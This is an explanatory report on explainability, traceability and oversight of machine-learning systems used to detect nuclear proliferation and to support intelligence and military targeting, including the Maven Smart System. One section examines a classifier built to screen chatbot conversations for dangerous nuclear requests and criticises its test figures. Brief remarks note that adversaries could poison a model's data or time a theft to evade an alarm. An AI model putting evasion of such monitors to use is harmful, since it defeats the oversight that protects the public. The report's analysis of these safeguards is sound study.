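# Explainability and oversight of AI in nonproliferation, intelligence and military decisions

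## What agencies use machine learning for, and what it means to explain a decision

In machine learning, a computer fits a calculation to examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Defence, intelligence and nonproliferation agencies use it when they collect more data than their staff can read. The results can prompt an inspection, influence a president's briefing or put a building on a target list, and whoever acts on them may later have to give reasons to a superior, a court or another government. Explainability is the degree to which a person can get correct, usable reasons for a particular output. Oversight is the broader work of checking the systems and the people who rely on them, and it can use tests, records and independent evidence as well as explanations.

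### Detection, analysis and targeting

Of the uses of machine learning described here, the search for secret nuclear weapons programmes has the fewest examples to learn from. Analysts look for signs that a state is producing nuclear material or building a weapon. A strong enough sign may lead to questions from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses inspections and measurements, known as safeguards, to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. PNNL's *Explainable AI* (2021) is an article from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory about its own research for the US government. In it, the scientist Mark Greaves contrasts this work with online shopping, where data are massive and a mistaken lawnmower recommendation does little harm. Data on weapons development are sparse, and a mistaken probability that a country has the bomb is far more serious. He concludes that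 the software must at least produce explanations, so that people can check its conclusions and use their own expertise to make up for gaps in its training. The laboratory develops explanation tools and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. There are too few true cases to measure well how often the software is right, so examining its reasons is one of the few ways left to check it.

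Intelligence analysts, by contrast, have more imagery than they can review. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Software that counts vehicles or flags objects for a closer look gives analysts more time for harder questions. Vehicles are common, so developers can label thousands of them and count the software's mistakes. Some mistakes still go unnoticed in daily use, because analysts have little reason to open images the software did not flag.

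Targeting staff use similar software to find targets and choose how to attack them. According to CSIS, US forces used the Maven Smart System, a map-based platform that combines sensor data and strike planning, to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Israel has used systems named Lavender and Gospel, which, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), process satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. Israel has disclosed little about how its systems work and denies that they select targets without human involvement, as Marijan (2025) points out in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada.

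On those official accounts, the software is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends while a person formally decides. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An officer who receives a recommendation can ask for the reasons behind it and reject it before anyone acts on it. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, the reasons for a particular strike may reach people only afterwards, so any case for trusting the weapon has to rest on earlier testing and on limits to where and when it operates. The distinction is less clear in practice. Someone who quickly approves a long list, with little on the screen except a score, has formally decided, even though the software has done most of the choosing.

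### Adoption since 2017

The American programme began on 26 April 2017, when the Department of Defense memorandum *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017) created a team to use computer vision to find and label objects in drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. The team's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, began with 38 classes of object and hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. He said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon" (Department of Defense, *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*). Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. Language models, which generate text and can summarise documents or answer questions, followed in November 2024, when Palantir and the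 AI company Anthropic announced that they would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. The Pentagon, which has used the name Department of War since 2025, recruited Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for national-security work in July of that year (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In a memorandum of 9 March 2026, obtained by DefenseScoop (2026), Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made the Maven Smart System a programme of record, with stable funding of its own. By then the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, which wanted to keep contract limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks, and by September it had moved Maven off Claude, according to the official in charge of the change (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to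 move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That month every US combatant command was using Maven, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes its spread into logistics and budgeting. After an appeals court upheld the exclusion of Anthropic on 25 September, the Pentagon told reporters that it had stopped using the company's products altogether (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

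### Why a trained model is hard to read

A trained model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. For example, a model that checks satellite images for weapons sites takes the brightness of every pixel as input and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The software multiplies the pixel values by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple curve, then does the same with the results, layer after layer. The score is written *f*(*x*; *w*), where *x* is the image and *w* is the whole set of weights. The weights start out random, so the first scores are worthless. Developers then feed in images that people have already labelled, measure how far each score is from its label, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this until the error stops falling, and then they fix the weights.

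An engineer with access to the finished model can inspect every weight and repeat every calculation. She will not find a weight that means "double fence", because what the model has learned about fences is spread across many weights that also serve other purposes. Marijan uses the common name for this, the black-box problem. Training makes it worse because it corrects wrong scores but not wrong reasons. If most of the weapons sites in the training images happened to be under snow, snow may raise the score as much as a fence does, and high accuracy on similar images would not reveal the mistake.

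An interpretable model avoids the problem because it is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. For example, a scorecard could give one point for a double fence and two for earth banks around the storage bays, and raise an alert at three points. But images consist of pixels, so a person or another model must first identify the fence and the banks. If a neural network does this, that step is still a black box. Language models can write out reasons on request, but they generate that text by the same kind of calculation as the answer, and it may not match what produced the answer.

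### One alert, several different questions

Suppose the image model gives a building in an industrial district a score of 0.93, and an analyst's screen shows the alert "probable weapons site."

An explanation of the alert might be that the fence and the earth banks raised the score most, and that without them it would have been 0.40. If a second method produces this account afterwards because nobody can read the model itself, it is a post-hoc explanation. Its value depends on its faithfulness, meaning whether the fence and banks really drove the score or only seem like plausible reasons for it. The US standards body NIST (2021) makes the same distinction in its four principles for explainable AI. Under one principle, individual users should be able to understand the explanation, and under another, it should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. NIST also asks for evidence or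 reasons with every outcome, and for "knowledge limits", which means that a system should run only in the conditions it was designed for and when it has enough confidence in its output. A model trained on desert sites would then give no output for a building in a forest.

Traceability is the ability to follow the alert back through the data, model version, settings and people that produced it. A good log might show that version 4.2 scored an image from Tuesday morning against a threshold that a named officer had lowered the week before. The same log might not show why the score was 0.93. Auditability is the ability of an independent checker to get those records and use them. If the log sits on a contractor's server and the contract keeps inspectors away from it, the contractor can trace the alert but nobody else can audit it.

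Writers on the subject do not use "interpretability" and "traceability" consistently. Marijan uses interpretability to mean that operators understand how a model works and why it gave a result, however complex the model is. Mishra and colleagues summarise traceability, one of the Pentagon's five ethical principles of 2020, as training staff in the skills they need to deploy AI, which by itself would not record how a system produced an alert. A demand for "interpretable" or "traceable" AI can therefore mean a simple model, a complete log or a training course, which differ considerably in cost and in what they reveal.

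The justification for a decision consists of the reasons that make it lawful and right. In response to the same alert, a government might order more satellite passes over the building, accuse its owner at the United Nations, or bomb it. The score is 0.93 in each case, but the government needs much stronger reasons to bomb the building than to photograph it again.

So a good explanation of an output does not necessarily justify the decision based on it. Suppose someone has checked that the fence and the banks drove the score, and that both exist. A commander who orders a strike on that basis may still be making a terrible mistake. The image may be nine days old, and families from a shelled neighbourhood may have moved in since. Or the plant may make explosives for mining, which requires the same banks and guards. Under the laws of war, the strike's legality depends on whether the building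 is a military objective at the time of attack, who is inside, and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A more detailed explanation of how the fence affected the score would not answer these questions.

The reverse also happens. This time nobody can explain the alert, and the analyst treats it as an anonymous tip. She looks into the building's owner and finds that he has been buying centrifuge parts through a front company. Her government passes the records to the IAEA, inspectors gain access, and their swabs pick up undeclared enriched uranium. The accusation rests on the records and the swabs, so it would be just as strong without the alert.

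That last test is useful, but it can make an analyst's findings look more independent of the machine than they are. An analyst who opens a file because of an alert already half expects a weapons site, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit researchers call automation bias. Because the alert also determines which building she examines, an unexplained bias in the model could send analysts to one country's factories and not another's, even if every case held up. The test also requires time and other sources. Proliferation analysts often have both, but they have few true cases on which to measure the software's error rate. Targeting staff usually have plenty of labelled examples of vehicles for testing, but very little time for each strike. An argument for or against explanation that is sound in one of these settings may fail in the other.

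### Who needs reasons, and for what

The workshop paper *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) proposes that developers and regulators ask to whom a system is interpretable, rather than whether it is interpretable. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies the roles from that paper to a bank's credit-scoring tool. Operators feed in data and receive the score, executors decide on the loan, creators build the tool, and examiners test or audit it. The applicant is the "decision-subject", the person the decision affects. The following list adapts these roles to the alert about the building.

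| Who | When | What they have to settle | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Within seconds | Whether to pass the alert on or discard it | The suspicious features marked on the image, and a warning if the scene is unlike the training data |
| Commander | Before approval | Whether to act, and to answer for it | Evidence from other sources, the age of the data, the system's record in similar conditions |
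| Lawyer and tester | Before fielding | Whether forces may use the system at all, and within what limits | Error rates by terrain and type of object, and the features on which the model generally relies |
| Investigator | Weeks or years afterwards | What went wrong, and who was responsible | The original image, the model version, what the screen showed, who approved what |
| Legislator or foreign government | Before giving money or support | Whether to believe the claim | Evidence that they can check without access to the model |

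A single explanation cannot serve everyone, if only because an operator cannot read in seconds what an investigator needs months to work through. People also need explanations of different scope. The operator and the commander want to know about this building, while the tester wants to know about every building the system is likely to meet. She can predict very little about the false alarms it will raise in mountains from a fence marked on one image. People also differ in what they already know. In a statement included in Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020), Jonathon Phillips, a co-author of NIST's draft principles, warned that reasons which satisfy an engineer might not work for someone with another background.

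Sorting people by job does not fully solve this. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that role-based lists confuse what a person knows with what that person needs from the system, and treat roles as more fixed than they are. A commander who spent ten years as an imagery analyst can make use of a marked fence, but her successor from the infantry may need someone to tell him that mining firms build the same kind of fence. The paper also cites earlier research on organisations that say they want to give users insight into their models, but where only the developers use the explanation methods in practice. If defence agencies follow the same pattern, the best explanations will reach the people who build the software but not those who act on its output.

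Secrecy further divides the audiences for an explanation. Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, which lets a military's own operators understand their systems, from external transparency towards other states and the public, and finds that armed forces are much more willing to offer internal transparency. One reason is that details of how a system works can show an adversary how to poison its data or interfere with it. A state that learns a double fence gave its building away can put a single fence around the next one. A government that wants to persuade its allies will therefore do better to show them procurement records and inspectors' samples than to explain its model, even accurately.

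The table has no row for the people affected by the decision. Someone refused a loan can ask the bank why, but the people inside a targeted building cannot question a strike beforehand and may never learn that software had a part in it. Investigators and legislators have to ask on their behalf, sometimes with very little information to start from. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespeople declined in November 2026 to confirm who was directing the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon had recently renamed the office in charge of the system the Super Intelligence Office, and by then the office's website listed only its chief and his deputy.

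## How machine learning is used to detect nuclear proliferation

A state that builds a nuclear weapon in secret has to obtain uranium or plutonium, process it and design a device around it. That takes buildings, equipment and specialists, and it leaves traces in satellite images, shipping records, scientific papers and sometimes the air downwind. Power stations, hospitals and mines leave many of the same traces. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in the US Department of Energy that looks after the American nuclear stockpile, is one of the main sponsors of research on telling weapons programmes from civilian activity. *Opportunities and Challenges for AI-Enhanced Decision Making in Nuclear Proliferation Detection*, a set of slides by NNSA programme manager Angela Sheffield, lists decisions that depend on this work, such as establishing what a facility does and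 choosing how to intervene. Sheffield argues that early signs matter most because they leave a government more options.

### What goes in and what comes out

Satellite images are the most familiar input. Avalos (2023) proposed training a model on Google Earth and other publicly available images of uranium mines, enrichment plants, reactors and similar sites, then using explanations of its outputs to judge how much to trust it. Such a model outputs a facility type and a score. Models can also estimate the composition of materials on the ground using data from airborne hyperspectral sensors, which split light into many narrow bands.

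Radiation detectors count gamma rays by energy, producing a graph called a spectrum whose peaks depend on which isotopes are present. Caesium-137, for instance, produces a peak at 662 kiloelectronvolts (keV). A model takes the counts and returns the most likely isotope. Shielding can hide a source from a detector that relies on the source's own radiation, so researchers at the University of Michigan fire radiation into a cargo container to provoke fission in any uranium or plutonium inside. They are developing a neural network to pick out the resulting neutrons (NNSA, 2021).

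Stations that watch for nuclear tests record vibrations in the ground and sample the air for isotopes that an explosion releases. An underground explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, whereas an earthquake shears it along a fault, so they produce different proportions of wave types. A model can use this difference to estimate the probability that an event was an explosion. It can be trained on thousands of earthquakes a year, but North Korea conducted only six nuclear tests from 2006 to 2017.

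Trade records and technical papers can reveal a programme before there is anything to photograph. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model from PNNL that sorts scientific abstracts into 60 disciplines, to help analysts follow what other countries are researching. Its accuracy was about 68%. Another PNNL tool, AJAX, answers analysts' questions about nuclear matters and retrieves documents containing the evidence, according to the laboratory's *Detecting Nuclear Threats with Artificial Reasoning* (2022). The developers present this as a remedy for the black-box problem. A retrieved document may not be what produced the answer, but an analyst who wants to know where a laboratory bought its furnace can read the document without relying on the model. For that purpose, the document is more useful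 than a faithful account of the model's calculation.

The same PNNL article describes how researchers compare electron-microscope images of seized nuclear material with a library of known samples. Humidity, the purity of the ingredients and other local conditions give each facility's product a distinctive texture, so the comparison can suggest where a sample came from, but only if the library includes material from that facility.

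### One diversion in 10,000 weeks

Suppose a model checks data from about 200 nuclear plants every week for a year, which comes to roughly 10,000 facility-weeks. In one of those weeks somebody diverts plutonium. The model detects 99% of diversions and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal weeks. The 9,999 normal weeks will then produce about 100 false alarms, while the diversion will produce 0.99 of a true one on average. The probability that any given alarm is real is

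0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. A developer could still truthfully describe the model as 99% accurate. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 normal weeks. Safeguards regulations often set the false-alarm probability at 5%. Applied to every facility-week in this example, that would mean about 500 false alarms.

An analyst can reach a firmer conclusion by combining an alarm with other evidence. Before the alarm, the odds of a diversion in a given week are 1 to 9,999. The alarm multiplies these odds by 99, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which makes them about 1 to 101. A second piece of evidence of the same strength would make them roughly even, and a third would make them about 97 to 1. Inspectors combined evidence informally long before machine learning. PNNL's *Sidestepping the Thin Data Problem in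 National Security* (2021) gives the example of an unimportant-looking piece of equipment and a slight discrepancy in a state's declared inventory, which together may expose something much larger.

The multiplication works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Two models that read the same faulty sensor will raise the same false alarm, so their agreement adds almost no evidence.

Reasons can help an analyst notice this. Suppose each of the 100 false alarms came with the name of the sensor that contributed most to it, and 80 of them pointed to sensors that technicians had recalibrated that week. If she set those 80 aside, the chance that any one remaining alarm was real would rise from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 21. She could not do this with only a list of scores. However, a plant operator who learns of her habit can steal plutonium during recalibration, when she is likely to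 dismiss the alarm.

The calculation assumes that the model really does detect 99% of diversions, and nobody can check this. Normal weeks are plentiful, so developers can measure the false-alarm rate quite well. But to show with 95% confidence that the model misses no more than 1% of diversions, they would have to test it on about 300 real diversions and it would have to detect them all, and no collection of that many real diversions exists.

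### Simulated plants and simulated thefts

For lack of real diversions, the national laboratories simulate them. Much of this work concerns reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel and separate out plutonium that can go into new fuel or into weapons. The plutonium moves through the plant as liquid and powder, so inspectors cannot count it as they count fuel assemblies. They draw up a balance instead:

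material unaccounted for = stock at the start + inputs − outputs − stock at the end.

If nobody has taken anything, the subtraction should give zero. In practice it never does, because every measurement contains a random error and usually a calibration error, and repeating the measurement reduces only the random error. In a plant that handles 10,000 kg of plutonium a year, a calibration error of 0.1% amounts to 10 kg. That is more than the IAEA's threshold of 8 kg, the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. Inspectors therefore depend on precise laboratory analysis of many samples, which is slow and expensive. But their method is fully interpretable, because the plant's owner can repeat the subtraction and dispute any number in it.

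In *Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards* (2021), Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues from Sandia National Laboratories and PNNL tested whether neural networks could use cheaper, less precise measurements to detect losses of nuclear material. They simulated about 100 operating years of a reprocessing plant, each lasting 270 days, with hourly values for five isotopes. They trained three networks, each on one part of the plant, to predict that part's readings when nothing was wrong. A second program marked the hours in which the gaps between predictions and readings were unusual. Random errors produce a few such hours at any plant, so the system raised an alarm only when many fell close together, for example in 10 of the last 15 hours.

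The researchers did not train this system on any thefts, so in principle it could detect a kind of theft that nobody had thought of. Unlike a single score for the whole plant, the gaps might also show inspectors which part of the plant to examine.

The team then simulated four patterns of loss and compared the system with the standard statistical test. Under ideal conditions, with plenty of training data, the best alarm threshold and no disturbances, the networks did better. When each sensor had its own calibration error, as sensors at real plants do, the networks did worse than the standard test, and very poorly on most of the losses. The networks compare signals from different places, so a sensor that reads 1% high next to one that reads 2% low can hide a loss. Calibrating the sensors against one another largely solved this in the simulation.

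A real plant would pose other difficulties. The networks' predictions did not return to their earlier accuracy after a simulated leak or equipment change, so someone would have to retrain the networks before inspectors could rely on them again. Losses that were already hard to detect became much harder to detect when the researchers cut the training data, and no plant can supply a century of records. The researchers also expected a system trained at one reprocessing plant to work badly at another of the same type. They concluded that such systems would probably supplement traditional accounting and were unlikely to replace it soon.

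The alternative is to train a model on labelled examples of theft, as Grimes, Wilson and colleagues (2021) did in a companion study, *Neural Assessment Of Non-destructive Assay For Material Accountancy*. Shoman and Honnold (2022), in *The Power of Priors*, tested how such a model handles thefts unlike those in its training examples, using a simulated uranium enrichment plant and three patterns of loss. They scored the model by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of losses caught, and for which a perfect score is 1.

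| Losses in the training data | Score on pattern 1 | Score on pattern 2 | Score on pattern 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 only | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Pattern 2 only | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Pattern 3 only | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Randomised, unrealistic losses | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The first model scored 0.99 on the theft pattern it was trained on but was useless against a different one. Testing it only on the training pattern would have hidden this weakness, which matters because a state that wants to avoid detection will look for a different pattern. Training on artificial losses that no thief would attempt made the model much better at detecting unfamiliar patterns, but its score on pattern 1 fell by more than half.

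Shoman and Honnold also used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to an output, to find out why. The models trained on artificial losses gave more weight to the measurements that a theft would change. When the researchers deliberately made parts of their simulation wrong, the model's performance hardly suffered, and SHAP showed that it had barely used the measurements from those parts. Engineers may therefore not need to simulate every pipe accurately, which would save a lot of work. The explanations here helped the developers, months or years before any inspector would see an alarm.

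Some groups have moved on to physical equipment. *Detecting and Quantifying Diversion in an Experimental Aqueous Reprocessing Loop* describes a test loop that circulates water and radioactive tracers to imitate leaks, blockages and theft. Muhammad and Branney (2021), in *Field Test Of A Machine Learning Technique For Safeguards Assessment*, reported a continuing trial at a working fuel fabrication plant. They wanted something cheap enough to install widely, since many IAEA monitoring systems are expensive because the agency has to be sure that nobody has tampered with the data.

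Shoman and Honnold wrote that machine learning has worked in safeguards on tasks with close commercial equivalents, such as reviewing surveillance video or searching text, but they considered its suitability for plant data unproven. Benjamin Wilson, a former IAEA inspector who worked on the simulated reprocessing plant, told PNNL in 2022 that inspectors were unlikely to use that approach in the near future.

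### Building physics into the model

When examples are scarce, developers can give a model some of the knowledge it would otherwise have learned from them. NNSA calls such methods "domain-aware" and held a workshop on them in February 2021, after an earlier one on explainability. *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* (Borders, Glenski et al., 2021) explains why commercial methods work poorly for proliferation detection. There may be only a handful of relevant events, each with thousands of measurements, so a model can easily find a combination of measurements that fits them all by chance and fails on the next event. Participants in one session concluded that purely data-driven models would lead to "spectacular failures in the wild."

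A talk listed in the Idaho National Laboratory workshop booklet *Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection* (2021) shows how to build physics into the structure of a neural network. A pump that turns 30 times a second vibrates at 30 hertz and at multiples of 30. If a network layer connects each of 1,000 frequencies to each of 1,000 outputs, training has to set a million weights, most of which can only pick up coincidences. Connecting each frequency only to its first ten multiples leaves about 10,000 weights. The network then needs far fewer examples of pumps, because its structure already contains the rule that their vibrations follow.

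Researchers can also use physics to generate training examples. Natalie Klein's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory wanted to identify materials from the air, but did not have images of every material in every kind of weather. According to NNSA, the team used physics and chemistry to calculate what the sensor would record under many conditions, and trained a neural network on the results. The network then identified materials in real data, including some in conditions that were not in its training data.

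Tom Grimes and his colleagues at PNNL used their knowledge to limit which patterns a network could rely on. A detector at a weapons site also picks up unrelated activity nearby, and a network trained there may come to rely on those surroundings. The team trained a network to identify how people were using an instrument in an isolated space, in a laboratory next door and in an adjacent building, while discarding any pattern that also indicated the background. Its results on the training data got worse, as expected, because some of the discarded patterns were useful clues. But on new data its error rate was about 25% lower than that of a conventional system, PNNL reported in its article on thin data.

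That is a real gain, but it comes from one experiment on one campus. The workshop's broader claims deserve more caution, because the presenters were mostly researchers describing their own methods to the agency that funds such work. Still, they had good reasons to expect an improvement, and those reasons didn't depend on the resulting model being readable. The network with restricted connections is still a black box, although its designers have limited the ways it can be wrong.

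NNSA also wants models to be explainable. Sheffield told PNNL in 2021 that decisions in national security "are made by people who demand transparency with the technologies." She also wanted tools to help developers understand how their own methods worked. Knowledge of physics makes such explanations easier to check. If a model's output depends on a peak at 662 keV, a physicist knows what should produce that peak and can look for a mistake.

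### What an explanation adds to a radiation alarm

Bandstra, Curtis and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining machine-learning models for gamma-ray detection and identification*, worked out what an explanation of a detection model's output could contain. They trained a network on simulated readings from a detector moving through a city, to classify each one-second spectrum as background radiation alone or as containing one of 24 sources, from medical isotopes to weapons-grade plutonium. Many of the signals were deliberately faint, and the network identified the right category only 30.9% of the time, compared with 4% for random guessing. An officer using this network would get many wrong answers and want a way to spot them.

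In one spectrum, the network gave iodine-131 a confidence of 88.5% and barium-133 a confidence of 9.0%. Telling them apart matters because hospitals use iodine-131 to treat patients, while barium-133 is an industrial source. Their strongest peaks, at 364 and 356 keV, are too close together for the detector to separate. An ordinary explanation of either score highlighted the same region of the spectrum, so it was little help in choosing between them. The researchers therefore calculated which parts of the spectrum favoured one isotope over the other. A modest excess around 600 to 650 keV, where iodine has another peak and barium has none, favoured iodine, and a slight excess between 250 and 300 keV favoured barium. The officer could then take a longer reading to see whether the peak near 637 keV grew.

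An explanation was also useful when the network misidentified a xenon-133 source as thallium-201 with 84.3% confidence. The explanation showed that the network had scored xenon lower because there was too little radiation at 90 to 100 keV. The researchers thought that shielding around the source had probably distorted the spectrum. With this explanation, an expert would have had grounds to doubt the answer, and a developer would have known to add more shielded sources to the training data.

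All four explanation methods that the team compared found the right peak for caesium-137. For thallium-201, the two that rely on the network's gradients highlighted the wrong parts of the spectrum, while SHAP and a related method, LIME, found roughly the right region. SHAP and LIME hide parts of the input and measure how the score changes. The team replaced the hidden parts with typical background radiation, because a flat line could itself have looked like an unusual source.

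The researchers could check the explanations because they used a simulation and knew which gamma rays came from the source, which an officer in the street would not know. They did not test whether the explanations helped officers make better decisions. Explanations also cannot supply information that the data lack. The network confused weapons-grade plutonium with reactor-fuel plutonium and americium even when the signal was strong, so an officer who learned that it had relied on the correct peak would still not know which material was in the van.

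Anderson and colleagues report a case in which a plausible explanation misled in a different way. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were classifying spectrograms, which are pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time. Experts expected a good model to focus on vertical stripes, and sometimes the explanations highlighted them. On closer inspection, a model first trained on everyday photographs was classifying the spectrograms as curtains. The explanation was faithful, since the stripes had produced the output, but anyone who looked at the highlighted picture without checking the label would have concluded that the model had recognized the signal.

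### From an alarm to a finding

An alarm becomes a finding when people confirm it by other means. At a declared plant, an inspector can check whether a sensor has failed or the operator has changed the fuel, compare the alarm with the plant's nuclear material accounts, and take samples for a laboratory to analyse. For a suspected secret site, analysts look for purchases, staff, power lines and other signs that distinguish an enrichment plant from a factory. The IAEA can then ask the state for an explanation and access. If the answers are unsatisfactory, its director general reports to the 35-country Board of Governors, which can find the state in breach of its obligations and refer it to the UN Security Council.

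Evidence of nuclear proliferation has to survive scrutiny by governments with opposing interests, whereas in most other uses of machine learning one organisation decides how much evidence is enough. The suspected state knows the site better than its accusers do and will look for mistakes. Some members of the IAEA's Board of Governors may be its allies or customers. Friendly governments may believe the accusation but still want evidence they can show their parliaments before agreeing to sanctions. None of these governments has any reason to accept a score from a model trained by another country's intelligence service.

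A correct observation can still lead to a false accusation, as the dispute over Iraq shows. In February 2003, Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, told the Security Council that Iraq had been buying high-strength aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges. The tubes existed and the purchases were suspicious, but IAEA inspectors examined the tubes, studied the documents and interviewed the people involved, and a month later they told the council that they had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything except rockets. A model that flagged the purchases because of the tubes' unusual specifications could have faithfully explained why it did so, even though the accusation was wrong.

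Secrecy makes it harder for a government to persuade others. It may be unable to show an image without revealing how sharp its satellites' pictures are, or a document without endangering the person who copied it. It can instead give inspectors a location and some questions so that they can collect their own evidence. Several laboratories can test swabs from a ventilation duct and reach the same answer without knowing why the inspectors went there, whereas outsiders cannot check an explanation of the model in that way.

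Explanations are therefore most useful before anyone makes an accusation. The IAEA cannot question a state about each of 100 false alarms. Every groundless request takes up inspectors' time and uses up some goodwill, and the state can cite it later when a request is justified. Explanations that help analysts discard 80 of those alarms contribute a great deal to the eventual finding, even if they never appear in it.

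Requiring an explanation before following up an alarm has a serious drawback. Borders and colleagues hope that machine learning will discover signs of proliferation that no expert has noticed, and experts will find such signs hard to understand, almost by definition. An agency that pursues only the alarms its staff understand will therefore keep finding the kinds of programme it already knows about. A sensible response is to require an explanation only for more drastic steps. An unexplained alarm is reason enough to order another satellite pass, but not to demand access to a military base.

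### Screening chatbot conversations

NNSA has also helped look for signs of proliferation in the questions people ask chatbots, a newer source. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA began in April 2024 by testing whether Anthropic's model Claude would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that in August 2025 the company announced a classifier that separates harmless conversations about nuclear subjects from worrying ones. NNSA had supplied a list of warning signs at a classification level that the company could use.

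Anthropic could not share its users' conversations for privacy reasons, and secrecy prevented NNSA from sharing everything it knew, so the company generated artificial test prompts from the agency's examples. NNSA then confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, with 96.2% of all labels correct. The company concluded that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

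The figures do not support such a strong conclusion. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. If the classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and made no other mistakes, an overall error rate of 3.8% means that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. Even with no false alarms among those 80, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.7% at the 95% confidence level. That would mean 37,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. The true rate may be far lower, but a test of this size cannot show it. The prompts were also based on the agency's own examples, so the detection rate is weak evidence of how well the classifier would catch a user who disguises his questions in a way the agency did not anticipate.

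Anthropic then applied the classifier to a share of Claude's real traffic. During a period of conflict in the Middle East, it wrongly flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic cleared these conversations using another program, which summarises several flagged conversations together and so provides context that a label on a single conversation lacks. The classifier also caught deliberately harmful prompts from the company's human testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic says the system performs well in use, but its account gives no error rates for real conversations.

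## How intelligence and targeting systems produce recommendations

An alarm about a suspected enrichment plant usually leads to months of checking, but a detection in a targeting system can reach an artillery battery or a bomber crew within minutes, after passing through several programs and people. Each step uses only part of the information from the step before, so reasons and doubts are lost.

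The Maven Smart System is the best case to follow because many people have described it, though never completely. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) draws on interviews with soldiers and contractors but leaves out details of the design because forces were still using the system. The Pentagon has demonstrated it publicly. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents, which are a vendor's account of its own product. For her book *Project Maven*, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson interviewed many of the people involved, including officials she does not name.

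### How Maven moved from intelligence to operations

Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first chief, was an intelligence officer who had struggled to assemble even basic records of roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson said that much of Cukor's fight was to "go around intelligence and deliver AI straight to operations." Intelligence staff normally assess a report before operators act on it. This takes time, but they also use it to record how reliable the source is and what else the evidence could mean. A platform that sends detections directly to operators has to preserve that information in some other way.

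The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, developed the platform with at least 21 companies in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Developers revised the software in 90-day cycles, and soldiers tested it, eventually with live ammunition. According to Probasco, General Michael Kurilla judged progress by the efficiency of targeting rather than by development milestones. This kept developers focused on what soldiers needed, but it probably gave them less reason to make sure the commander learned of doubts about a detection, since that does little for efficiency.

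In 2022 the Biden administration divided the work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the military and the intelligence agencies, took over the models that detect objects. The Pentagon's digital and AI office paid for the map platform, and the Feinberg memorandum of March 2026 gave that office full oversight of it. The people who knew how the detection models fail therefore worked in a different organisation from the people who ran the platform.

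### From sensor to dot

Suppose a radar satellite passes over a town and records an object beside a warehouse. The object and its scores are invented, but the steps that follow come from public accounts of Maven.

US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, connected Maven to 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson. Unnamed industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), found that the sources include satellite and drone imagery, mobile-phone locations, social media analysis and infrared sensors. Cukor said that before such systems, analysts spent 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. Analysts therefore also missed evidence, often because they had no time to retrieve it.

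Breaking Defense (2025) reported that planners can choose which datasets appear on their map. The software also hides data from users who lack the clearance or role to see them, which lets allies share the platform. But an empty area on the map can mean that a sensor detected nothing there, that no sensor covered the area, that the user turned off a layer, or that the user isn't cleared to see the data. Unless the screen shows which of these is the case, the user may mistake missing data for an absence of civilians or enemy forces.

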